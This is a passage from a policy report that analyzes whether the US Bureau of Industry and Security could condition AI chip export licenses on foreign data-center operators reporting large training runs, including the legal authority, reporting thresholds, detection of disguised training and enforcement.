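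BIS's own conduct also counts against the view that the 2023 rule already covers the largest rentals of computing power. The National Law Review objects that the rule did not expressly cover computing power sold as a service. When BIS published corrections to the rule in 2024, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* listed several open questions, including whether BIS might impose further controls on access to cloud computing for AI development. If the rule already covered the largest rentals, BIS could have said so then. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS said that cloud training for Chinese customers "may" need a license, and tied the requirement to military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

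Most law firms describe a gap in the earlier rules. Legal 500 states flatly that US controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney writes more cautiously that the older rules "arguably" did not prevent it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to a gap in one place and a "perceived gap" in another, which leaves BIS some room to argue that the older rules already restricted remote access.

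The proposed condition does not depend on who is right about 2023, since BIS would tell the operator about its duty before the chips shipped. The dispute is still a good reason to write the condition out in full, including what counts as a training run. BIS has read a 50 percent test into the word "for", and operators will not want to guess how it will read other terms.

### The Remote Access Security Act

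Congress has considered settling the matter by statute. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities ECRA lets the government control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a license for remote access itself, even when nothing is shipped, and penalize people who provided or used it without one.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and had passed an earlier version in the previous Congress. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. WilmerHale reported that it had not become law by mid-November. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

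Another bill might overtake it. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put that bill and two others into the annual defense package, which had not yet passed. A ban on remote access from China would give BIS firmer legal support for parts of its November rule, but not for asking about US customers.

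BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, but BIS went ahead without one. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, also said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" such access.

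Someone challenging the November rule would quote these speeches, but a court might not give them much weight. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, to avoid a lawsuit over it. The Supreme Court has also warned against using bills that never passed to interpret an earlier law. But when the court decided in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, it relied partly on the agency's long-standing denials that it had the power. BIS's cloud advice is a similar denial, although in the tobacco case Congress had also passed several laws that assumed the FDA lacked the power.

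This mainly affects BIS's power to control the service directly. The bill would let BIS require a license even when no chip is moving, but the proposed condition would be part of a license for moving chips. BIS seems to have recognized the difference. In the same month that the House passed the bill, BIS began requiring Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their remote users as a term of the export license.

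The bill would probably not help BIS learn about the American developer. It defines remote access as access "by a foreign person", so it would not cover an American company logging in to a Malaysian data center. One of the bill's cosponsors described it as limited to people from countries such as China and Russia, but the text covers any foreigner whose use of the chips could pose a serious risk. The developer's foreign engineers might count as foreign persons, but it would be odd to base a report about an American company on the nationality of a few employees. The developer's lawyers might even cite the definition as evidence that Congress did not have Americans in mind when it considered remote access.

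### Why ask about an American?

Congress listed the purposes of export controls in section 1752 of ECRA. The United States may restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security, or when doing so is necessary to significantly further US foreign policy. Controls are also meant to keep items from being used in weapons programs, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, and to protect human rights. Congress wanted the government to use controls "only to the extent necessary" and after considering their effect on the economy.

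The important question is why BIS wants the information, because nothing in this list makes a customer's nationality decisive. BIS could want the information for two quite different purposes.

BIS might want to know about US customers so that it can stop adversaries from misusing the chips. An American developer can work for a hidden Chinese client, and the November rule already covers such arrangements. If operators reported only customers who looked suspicious, they would miss well-hidden clients. Reports on every large run would also let BIS check an operator's figures. If a site has 30,000 chips and the reported runs account for 12,000, BIS can ask who is using the rest. A foreign government might also steal a powerful model from a data center in Malaysia, no matter who trained it there.

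The developer could object that this is more than is "necessary", since it has American owners and an established business and could instead certify that it has no Chinese client. That objection is reasonable against a long questionnaire about every customer. It is weak against a short report on the few customers who rent enough chips for a very large training run, because a certificate is least reliable in the cases that most worry BIS, and the report would not stop the developer from doing anything.

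Alternatively, the government might want to enforce domestic safety rules. Suppose Congress required American developers to report any training run above a certain size and to test the resulting model. A developer might then rent chips in Malaysia, hoping nobody would notice. A report from the data center operator would expose the omission, which is what made the license condition attractive in the first place. But the government would be using an export license to check whether an American company was complying with American law, and no foreign country need have played any part in the violation.

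The government could argue that a sufficiently dangerous model threatens national security no matter who trains it. ECRA refers to weapons of mass destruction and terrorism without limiting those concerns to particular countries, and a model might help someone build a weapon. This argument has some force if officials have evidence about a particular model. But if it justified monitoring every large training run, it would also justify almost any AI safety rule, because almost any such rule could be described as preventing a future weapon. BIS could then regulate the whole industry through its chip purchases.

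The structure of ECRA also favors the developer. Besides the power to control items, Congress gave the government power over what Americans do abroad in connection with a short list of subjects, including nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services. Training a commercial model is not on the list. BIS could answer that the condition binds the operator, not the developer. That is formally true, but a court might give the argument less weight if the report's whole purpose was to regulate the developer.

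Many conditions would serve both aims. Questions about the developer's name, its client, and the size and dates of the run would help to detect a hidden Chinese customer and also to check a domestic filing. BIS could probably defend those questions if it explained them in terms of misuse by adversaries and had evidence that the risk was real. It would have more trouble defending a question about safety tests, because it would learn little from the answers about where computing power was going.

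### What BIS could do with the answers

Section 1761 of ECRA requires BIS to withhold from the public any information it obtains through license applications or reporting requirements, unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest. This would cover the operator's report, so a competitor could not get it with an ordinary freedom of information request.

BIS must still give this information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or the senior member of the minority party asks. The committee is supposed to keep confidential material private unless it decides that withholding the material would be contrary to the national interest. Licensing records have become public this way. According to Lau and colleagues, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released records on November 19, 2026, showing that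 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. The records included quantities for individual companies, including 150,000 for Tencent. An American developer might reasonably fear that details of its next model would reach the press the same way.

ECRA is less clear about sharing information with other parts of the government. It directs agencies that enforce export controls to exchange information with one another, but an office responsible for AI safety would not ordinarily be one of them. However, the duty of secrecy concerns public disclosure, and ECRA does not expressly prohibit BIS from passing a report to another federal office or that office from acting on it. The Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, would make officials cautious. State regulators would have more difficulty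 getting the report, because giving it to them might count as disclosure outside the federal government and require a decision by the Secretary.

BIS could therefore probably tell a federal safety office that a report did not match what a developer had filed. Its legal position would be weaker if it collected the reports for that purpose, because it can demand only the information it needs to carry out ECRA. BIS must already have a proper reason when it collects information, though it may be able to use the information for something else later.

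The Stored Communications Act might also limit what the operator can disclose about its customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited the Act against the 2024 cloud proposal, but it is uncertain whether it binds a Malaysian company with no American operations. The Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so the operator could avoid this problem by putting a consent clause in its rental contract. A developer that refused to sign would have to get chips elsewhere.

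### Rules without comments, and review by the courts

BIS would need ECRA's exemption from advance public comment to impose a reporting duty quickly on every recipient in Malaysia. It could put the same duty in one operator's license without the exemption, because a license is not a general rule.

Congress also exempted BIS's work under ECRA from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies normally sue federal agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. That decision could help a company challenging a license condition, but the court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not straightforwardly apply to a lawsuit against BIS.

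An operator or developer could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers. The second claim requires more than showing that BIS probably misread ECRA. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a long football throw that rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, made such a claim in 2022. It argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to list companies for human rights abuses, and the federal appeals court in Washington found the claim unlikely to succeed.

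The odds would be different in a criminal prosecution, where a judge would have to decide what ECRA means before anyone could be convicted and would probably not defer to BIS. If the case depended on the 2023 rule, the judge would be interpreting BIS's own regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only when the text is truly ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered judgment and does not take people by surprise. BIS would struggle to meet that last requirement because it published the opposite advice about cloud computing for so long.

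Few operators would sue, because a company that wants more chips next year has little to gain from fighting the agency that licenses them. The developer has more reason to sue, since its information is at stake and it has made no agreement with BIS, but it would face the same demanding standard and would first have to find out about the condition. BIS could therefore probably impose a reporting condition for years without a court testing it, though careful officials would still want a sound legal basis.

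The fourth of the five premises, that a condition may concern an American customer with no tie to a country of concern, is the weakest. The third is stronger than BIS's old advice on cloud computing suggests, because that advice was about selling a service, and BIS would be attaching its condition to a shipment of chips. The fourth has no similar defense if the real aim is domestic safety. Congress wrote ECRA to control what foreign countries and dangerous users can obtain, and even the bill it considered for remote access covers only foreigners. BIS can justify asking about an American in order to find a hidden adversary, but it would need a new statute to ask in order to supervise the American.

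## What a training-run reporting condition would require of an operator

The license condition below is hypothetical. It again assumes a Malaysian operator whose supplier needs a license for the 30,000 chips.

1. The operator reports on every customer that reaches the sizes in clause 3. It marks a customer as a US developer if the customer is organized under US law, has its headquarters in the United States, or is controlled by a company that meets either test.
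2. A training run is all the computing that sets or changes the weights of one model, wherever it takes place. It includes restarts, fine-tuning, and answers that a model generates for use in its own training.
3. The operator files a capacity notice when a customer will have enough chips to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. It files a run report when a customer plans a training run of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
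4. A capacity notice gives the customer's name and owners, the number and type of chips, and the dates of access. A run report adds the purpose of the run, the developer's client if it has one, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, and any other sites involved.
5. Both are due 14 days before the customer starts, or as soon as the operator learns of the plan. The operator then reports chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented) every month, and the final size of the run within 15 days of its end.
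6. The reports go to BIS, with a copy to the developer and none to the chip seller.

### The customer, the run and the threshold

Clause 1 covers companies headquartered in the US or under US control, as well as those organized under US law. Otherwise, a California developer could avoid it by signing the rental contract through an Irish subsidiary. Clause 1 also makes the operator report foreign customers, because an American developer would otherwise have a reason to pose as a foreign one, and because BIS has a stronger legal case if it is looking for misuse of the chips by anyone.

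The definition of a training run has to account for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a developer adjusts the model's weights based on how good the answers are. Producing the answers is the same kind of work as serving a finished model to users, so a definition that covers only the weight adjustments could leave out much of the computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and running models may become an unreliable basis for regulation. Clause 2 counts the computing used to produce answers if the developer uses them to train the same model. It does not count experiments on models that the developer discards.

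The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order and in the diffusion rule's control on model weights. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) favors a threshold in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. It also recommends that the government review the number regularly. The government might lower it if training methods improve, or raise it if defenses against misuse do.

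BIS could do the conversion for the operator by listing the equivalent number of each licensed chip. At 40 percent of peak speed, performing 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days takes about 9,800 H100s. Few customers rent that many, and some who do will only be running finished models. Capacity notices would include these customers even though they hadn't trained anything, which is why the notices require so little information.

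### What the operator can see and what it must ask

Cloud companies already know a good deal about their customers without reading their data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers for *Governing Through the Cloud*. The table combines their findings with the items in the hypothetical condition.

| Information | Who has it | How far BIS could rely on it |
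|---|---|---|
| Name, owners, payment details, internet addresses | Operator | Customers can give false details or use a front company |
| Number of chips and hours rented | Operator, from its bills | Very hard to falsify, but gives only an upper limit on training |
| Power draw and network traffic between machines | Operator | Customers can change the patterns, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators | Same weakness |
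| Code, training data and model settings | Customer | Operators normally cannot inspect them |
| Purpose, client, total operations, safety measures | Customer | Operator can check some answers for plausibility |

Egan and Heim suggested that providers verify a customer's identity by collecting proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners, then checking them against government registries. They also suggested that providers ask what the computing power is for and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. An established American developer could supply all this in a day or two, since its bank will have asked for most of it.

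Chip-hours are the operator's best evidence of a training run's size. If a developer rents 30,000 H100s for 98 days, the chips can perform at most about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers. If the developer reports 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it is claiming to have used 40 percent of that capacity, which is believable. If it reports 10<sup>25</sup>, it is claiming to have used 4 percent, and the operator's power records would probably show that the chips were far busier. Heim and colleagues caution that power use does not rise in simple proportion to the work done, so the operator can use these records to detect a large understatement but not a small one.

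The operator can't tell from chip-hours how many models the developer trained, so it must ask, and it has few ways to check the answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as a low-effectiveness check. In this case, the check would confirm only that the customer's declared use fits its business of developing AI. The paper rates audits of how much computing capacity a cloud provider has allotted to each customer as medium, but nobody uses such audits for export controls yet.

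Safety measures are even harder to verify, because an operator would have to see a customer's code or data to confirm that the customer had tested its model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues hope that protected areas inside modern chips will eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but when they wrote, these methods were unproven in commercial use. A question about safety tests also has the weakest legal basis, so the hypothetical condition leaves it out.

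A run report should separate what the operator measured from what the developer told it. If the operator copies the developer's figure for total operations, BIS will receive the same number twice and may mistake the second for independent confirmation.

### Telling training from other work

A developer might tell the operator that it is only running a finished model for its users. The operator could test this without reading any code, because training leaves physical traces. Running a model takes one forward pass through it for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. It then updates the weights.

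In 2024 there was encouraging but limited evidence that software could recognize these traces. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that used records from a research computing center to distinguish AI workloads from one another with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that real customers' work would be more varied, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

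*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) has since tested the idea on disguised training. The researchers recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips routinely produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, covering training, running models, and other work such as graphics and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier against them. When they withheld one family at a time from its training, it still averaged 95.2 percent on disguises designed without inside knowledge. It scored only 43 to 87 percent against attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It did best on work spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 percent,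 and any run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be spread over several chips.

The classifier also mistook other work for training 3.06 percent of the time. If those errors fell at random on 30,000 chips only running models, about 900 would appear to be training at any moment. An operator could deal with random errors by looking at the whole cluster over several days. It would have more trouble with a customer whose legitimate work consistently resembles training.

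Software readings are useful when an honest operator is checking a customer who may be hiding something, because an ordinary cloud customer cannot alter them. But whoever controls the machines can forge them, so other researchers have measured electricity use from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They distinguished training a model from running one and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. The update to the weights was the clearest sign of training.

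They then tested the classifier on four disguises, keeping each one out of its training until the test. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed decoy work with a form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised that figure to at least 98 percent.

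Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that a customer had declared and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognize training. On one H200, this flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals that contained hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the check depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 intervals of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the check missed one of the hidden runs completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

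A probe on every chip would be impractical at a site with 30,000 of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulations to test what a single meter on a building's power supply could detect, because they had no measurements from a real site. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid 73 percent of five-minute intervals, but the method still caught 87 percent of disguised runs within a day. The researchers also note that running a model on large batches of stored text can produce a similar rhythm.

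None of these researchers tested a commercial cluster with thousands of chips, and recognizing that a workload is training does not establish its size. Disguising a large training run would still be expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, which would add roughly $55 million to $320 million if the losses were the same at that scale. Few developers would pay that much to avoid a report, since reporting would not stop them from training.

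For now, BIS would do better to require operators to keep power and network records than to make them report whatever a classifier flags. An operator that sees signs of undeclared training could ask the customer about it and tell BIS if the answer does not match the records.

### When BIS would find out

The estimate of fourteen weeks for a run on the 30,000 chips rests on an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed:

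989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.42 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per day

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.42 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 2.93 million H100-days

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 98 days on 30,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but by the same arithmetic such a cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

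Newer chips shorten the run. The GB300, which the Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain, performs roughly 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At the same 40 percent utilization, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 1.16 million chip-days, or 39 days on 30,000 chips.

Suppose the developer starts on January 5. The run ends around April 12 on H100s and around February 12 on GB300s.

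| Report | Date | Run on H100s | Run on GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice 14 days ahead | December 22 | Not started | Not started |
| First monthly report | About February 1 | 28 percent complete | 70 percent complete |
| Half-yearly report, as in the 2024 data center program | July 15 | Finished three months earlier | Finished five months earlier |

If the developer trained using 8-bit numbers, which the GB300 handles about twice as fast, and kept the same 40 percent, it would finish around January 24, so even the first monthly report would come too late.

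Monthly reports also fail if BIS words the trigger badly. If the operator had to report a run only once it reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the duty would not apply until the H100 run's last day, and the operator would file at the beginning of May. Clause 3 avoids this by basing the trigger on what the customer plans. Some developers will plan a smaller run and then extend it, but the monthly chip-hours would show that.

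How soon BIS needs to know about a training run depends on what it wants to do. A half-yearly report may be enough to catch a developer that failed to report a run, because BIS can still detect the omission months later. To find a hidden Chinese client before it receives a finished model, BIS needs to know before the run ends.

Advance notice poses a greater risk to the developer's confidentiality, because a competitor would learn much more from the start date and size of a coming run than from the same facts six months later. Some notices would also describe runs that developers then postpone or cancel. BIS could reduce the confidentiality risk by asking for only the capacity notice before the run and the rest in the first monthly report. Officials would still have the full details about 11 days before the end of a 39-day run.

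### Runs split between operators

Suppose the developer trains for 49 days in Malaysia, copies the half-finished model to another operator's 30,000 H100s and trains for 49 days more. Neither site reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a threshold applied to each site separately would miss the run. Banks have the same problem with customers who divide a large cash deposit into several small ones to stay below the reporting limit. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try something similar.

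The words "wherever it takes place" in clause 2 make the whole run reportable, but an operator hosting half of it will know about the other half only if the developer discloses it. The capacity notice does not depend on the developer's honesty. Each operator would report a customer renting 30,000 chips, and BIS could see that both notices were for the same customer and that one rental began as the other ended. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommended tracking the rate of computing as well as the total. Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law may restrict competing providers from sharing information about their customers, and sending the notices to BIS also avoids this problem.

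A developer could still rent 9,500 H100s from each of three operators, stay below the capacity threshold at every site, and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 103 days. BIS could lower the threshold to 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days, or about 980 H100s. The November rule's 12 million TPP threshold already requires operators to look into the owners of customers near that size, so identifying these customers would take little extra work. But BIS would receive many more notices about companies that do not train large models.

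Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic about catching split training runs. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this optimism depends on each provider being able to recognize training on its own chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which a developer trains across sites linked by ordinary internet connections, each with no more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. No practical capacity notice would catch sites that small.

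### Resellers

If a Singapore reseller rents all 30,000 chips and sublets 25,000 to the American developer, the operator's only customer is the reseller. To cover the developer, the condition would have to define a customer as anyone who uses the chips "directly or through another person", and require the operator to impose the same reporting duty on the reseller by contract.

The size thresholds should apply to the companies that ultimately use the chips, because otherwise a reseller with a thousand small customers would trigger pointless notices. The operator would still report the reseller's total, and the reseller would either name any customer above the threshold or certify that it had none. The operator could check that certification against network traffic, since 25,000 chips training one model exchange data in a way that chips divided among a thousand customers do not.

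Resellers will not want to give their best customers' names to an operator that could approach those customers directly. BIS could let resellers report directly to the government. The operator and the reseller would then file separate reports on the same chips, and both would need to quote the same contract number so that BIS did not count one training run twice.

### Leasing the whole building

The developer might instead lease the building and its chips for five years and run the machines with its own staff, while the operator supplies power, cooling and repairs. The operator could argue that it was now a landlord with no cloud customer to report. The condition should therefore cover anyone to whom the operator gives "possession or use" of the licensed chips, under any kind of contract.

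That wording triggers a capacity notice on the first day of the lease, but the notice gives little information about how the developer uses the chips afterward. In one year, 30,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform about 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer could use that capacity for three training runs above the threshold, or for none if it mainly serves its users. It would have to tell the operator about each run, and the operator would have lost most of its means of checking because the developer would control the software readings from the chips.

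An ordinary electricity bill could show that a data center was busy, but not whether its chips were training a model. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter needs to take at least two readings per second to detect the pattern of power use that training produces, whereas utility meters typically record every 15 or 30 minutes. BIS could require the operator to install a faster meter.

Detailed power records are sensitive because they would show when each run started, paused and finished. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals like these to work out the design of a model, though those attackers measured much closer to the chip than a building's meter does. The operator could keep the records on site for inspectors and send BIS only a monthly statement of whether they matched what the developer had declared.

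### Fine-tuning an existing model

Clause 2 counts all the computing behind a model, including its original training. If a developer downloads a published model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and adjusts it for an afternoon on eight chips, the result meets the threshold in clause 3. Taken literally, the condition would make operators report thousands of trivial projects.

Counting only new operations would solve that problem, but it would let developers avoid reporting by splitting a training run. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the United States, add 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in Malaysia and describe the second stage as fine-tuning. That second stage would exceed the diffusion rule's allowance for fine-tuning, which is 25 percent of the original operations. But for a model that originally took 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the allowance would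 exempt up to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> more, which is more than many complete training runs use.

A fixed minimum works better for reporting. Clause 3 could cover a run only if the model's total reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least 10<sup>25</sup> of them are new. That much new computing would take about ten days on all 30,000 H100s, so ordinary business fine-tuning would fall far below the minimum, while the developer with the two-stage model would have to report. Developers that start from someone else's model may not know how much computing went into it, so the form should let them give an estimate and its source.

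The size threshold for reporting would miss small projects that change a model in dangerous ways, such as fine-tuning that removes its safeguards. This fine-tuning can take so little computing that any size threshold low enough to catch it would make the operator report nearly every customer.

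## Which foreign data centers a condition would reach, and whether they would comply

The condition drafted above is for a Malaysian operator whose supplier needs a license. If the operator is in another country, has an American owner or already has its chips, BIS may have no license to attach the condition to. The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 to six versions of the 30,000-chip case.

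| Version of the case | Is there a license to carry a condition? | What BIS would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign operator in an allied country | No | Create a license requirement for large orders, with an exemption for operators that report |
| Foreign operator in Malaysia | Yes | Write the condition and clarify who counts as an end user |
| American-owned recipient in Malaysia | No, but BIS gets monthly reports on shipments | Add training runs to the reports and make the owner file them |
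| Site in the Emirates | Only if a recipient or end user is not on BIS's approved list | Make reporting a term of staying on the list |
| Chips delivered before the condition existed | No, until the operator needs a license for more | Cover the older chips in the next license |
| Chips from a non-US supplier outside BIS's practical control | No | No change to license terms would help |

### Norway and other allies

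As with the German operator in the opening case, a foreign company would own the chips at a planned data center in Norway and rent them to Americans. OpenAI announced the project, Stargate Norway, in July 2025. Nscale, a British cloud company, would build the data center near Narvik and own it jointly with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. They planned to install 100,000 NVIDIA chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as one of the first customers. In September 2025 Microsoft also signed a contract for computing power at Narvik.

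BIS may have come close to requiring licenses for Norway. Before the November rule came out, The Information reported that it would cover Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Non-American data centers in the listed countries would have had to disclose recipients and end uses. BIS left both countries off the published list, so suppliers to Narvik need a license only if the site will serve restricted companies above the threshold.

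BIS has several ways to require a license for chip exports to Norway. The Commerce Secretary could add Norway to the five listed countries, but that would mean labeling an ally a diversion risk to learn about its data centers' American customers. BIS could also send a supplier what WilmerHale calls an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for specified shipments, but BIS would need some evidence that the chips might serve restricted companies.

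BIS could write a new rule better suited to the purpose, requiring a license in every country for very large orders but exempting operators that agree to report large training runs. Allies might accept this more easily because it would treat them all alike. BIS already exempts American-owned recipients in Malaysia on similar terms. However, the new rule would bring back a worldwide license requirement soon after BIS abolished one.

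### Foreign and American owners in Malaysia

For a foreign operator in Malaysia, BIS can attach the condition without amending any rule. BIS should first state that only a company that takes possession of the chips can claim the exemption for American end users. Otherwise an operator with one large American tenant might claim the exemption, and the condition would fail in the case it was written for.

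An American-owned recipient already has the exemption. In May 2025, for example, Microsoft opened a group of data centers around Kuala Lumpur that it runs for its own cloud customers. BIS could amend the monthly reports to ask about large training runs at such sites, but the American owner would have to file them, including in months when no chips arrived. The company sending the chips files the reports now, and an outside supplier would not know what a tenant did six months after delivery.

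The number of these American-owned sites may fall. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that he had not yet told his staff about the idea and that it was unclear how the government would enforce it. A tax on building but not on renting would encourage developers to rent from foreign operators, the arrangement that American customer checks miss.

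### The Gulf

Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building for OpenAI, is probably the closest real example of the opening case. The partners announced that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. But BIS currently has no license there to attach a condition to, because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are on its list of approved recipients. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the list also includes Core42, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

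The definition of "end user" matters here too, but with the opposite effect. If BIS counted remote tenants as end users, G42's supplier would need a license whenever a tenant was not on the list (Anthropic was not on it in July 2026), but the Malaysian operator's supplier might no longer need one. BIS therefore can't use the same definition to require a license in both countries.

BIS could instead make reporting a condition of staying on the list, as it did with the requirement that G42 and Core42 become American companies by April 2027 (April 6 according to Covington, April 10 according to Egan and colleagues). BIS's Federal Register summary links license-free access to a May 2025 US-UAE agreement on AI, so the Emirati government would probably expect a say in new terms. BIS might start with companies that apply to join the list, since they have no existing arrangement to lose.

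Saudi Arabia currently offers a clearer opportunity. In November 2025 xAI and Humain announced plans for a data center there of at least 500 megawatts, which Humain would develop and xAI would use. Suppliers still need a license to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, but BIS now presumes that it will approve applications for the group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, according to A&O Shearman. That presumption would make it harder for BIS to refuse a license only because the operator rejected a reporting clause.

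### Chips already delivered, and chips from elsewhere

Suppose the Malaysian operator received its chips in 2025, when its supplier needed no license. The November rule covers chips already in place only if they serve restricted companies, so the operator can rent them to an American developer without asking BIS.

BIS could try to declare unreported training a restricted use, but it would then be regulating the rental itself, where its legal case is weakest. It would do better to wait for the operator's next chip order. If the operator wants 10,000 GB300s, BIS can license them on condition that the operator reports training runs on every advanced chip at the site. BIS could justify including the older chips because a developer might use both kinds in one run. The new chips would add as much computing power as about 25,000 H100s, so the operator would have a strong reason to agree. The condition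 would not reach an operator that never expands.

The foreign direct product rule can also cover chips that foreign companies design, so the main practical exceptions are Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend line. BIS believes Huawei probably needed American technology to make these too, but Huawei does not apply for licenses to ship them, so BIS has no license to attach a condition to.

American developers would have their own reason to avoid a data center that uses Ascend chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using these chips anywhere in the world could violate the EAR, so a developer that trained on them to avoid being reported would risk breaking a rule that applies to it directly.

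### What BIS can do to an operator that does not report

The operator will want spare parts as well as more American chips. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, 30,000 chips would have roughly 2,700 such faults a year. Many might need only a restart, but an operator that could not replace failed chips would gradually lose capacity.

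The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke a license, which stops chips that have not yet arrived. It can also put the operator on the Entity List, so other suppliers need licenses too. In the November rule, BIS warns foreigners involved in evasion that they could face listing and temporary export bans. That warning is about service to restricted companies, but breaking a reporting condition would also violate the Export Control Reform Act.

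Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. For a shipment of 30,000 chips at $30,000 each, the maximum is $1.8 billion if BIS treats the whole shipment as one transaction. Collecting it would be difficult if the operator had no property in the United States. Two of BIS's largest recent penalties were against American companies, which are easier to collect from. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, and Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026 over equipment for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

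The ZTE case is better evidence of how a foreign company might respond. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, admitted in 2017 to illegal sales to Iran, then lied to BIS about disciplining the employees involved. BIS cut it off from American exports in April 2018. Within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS.

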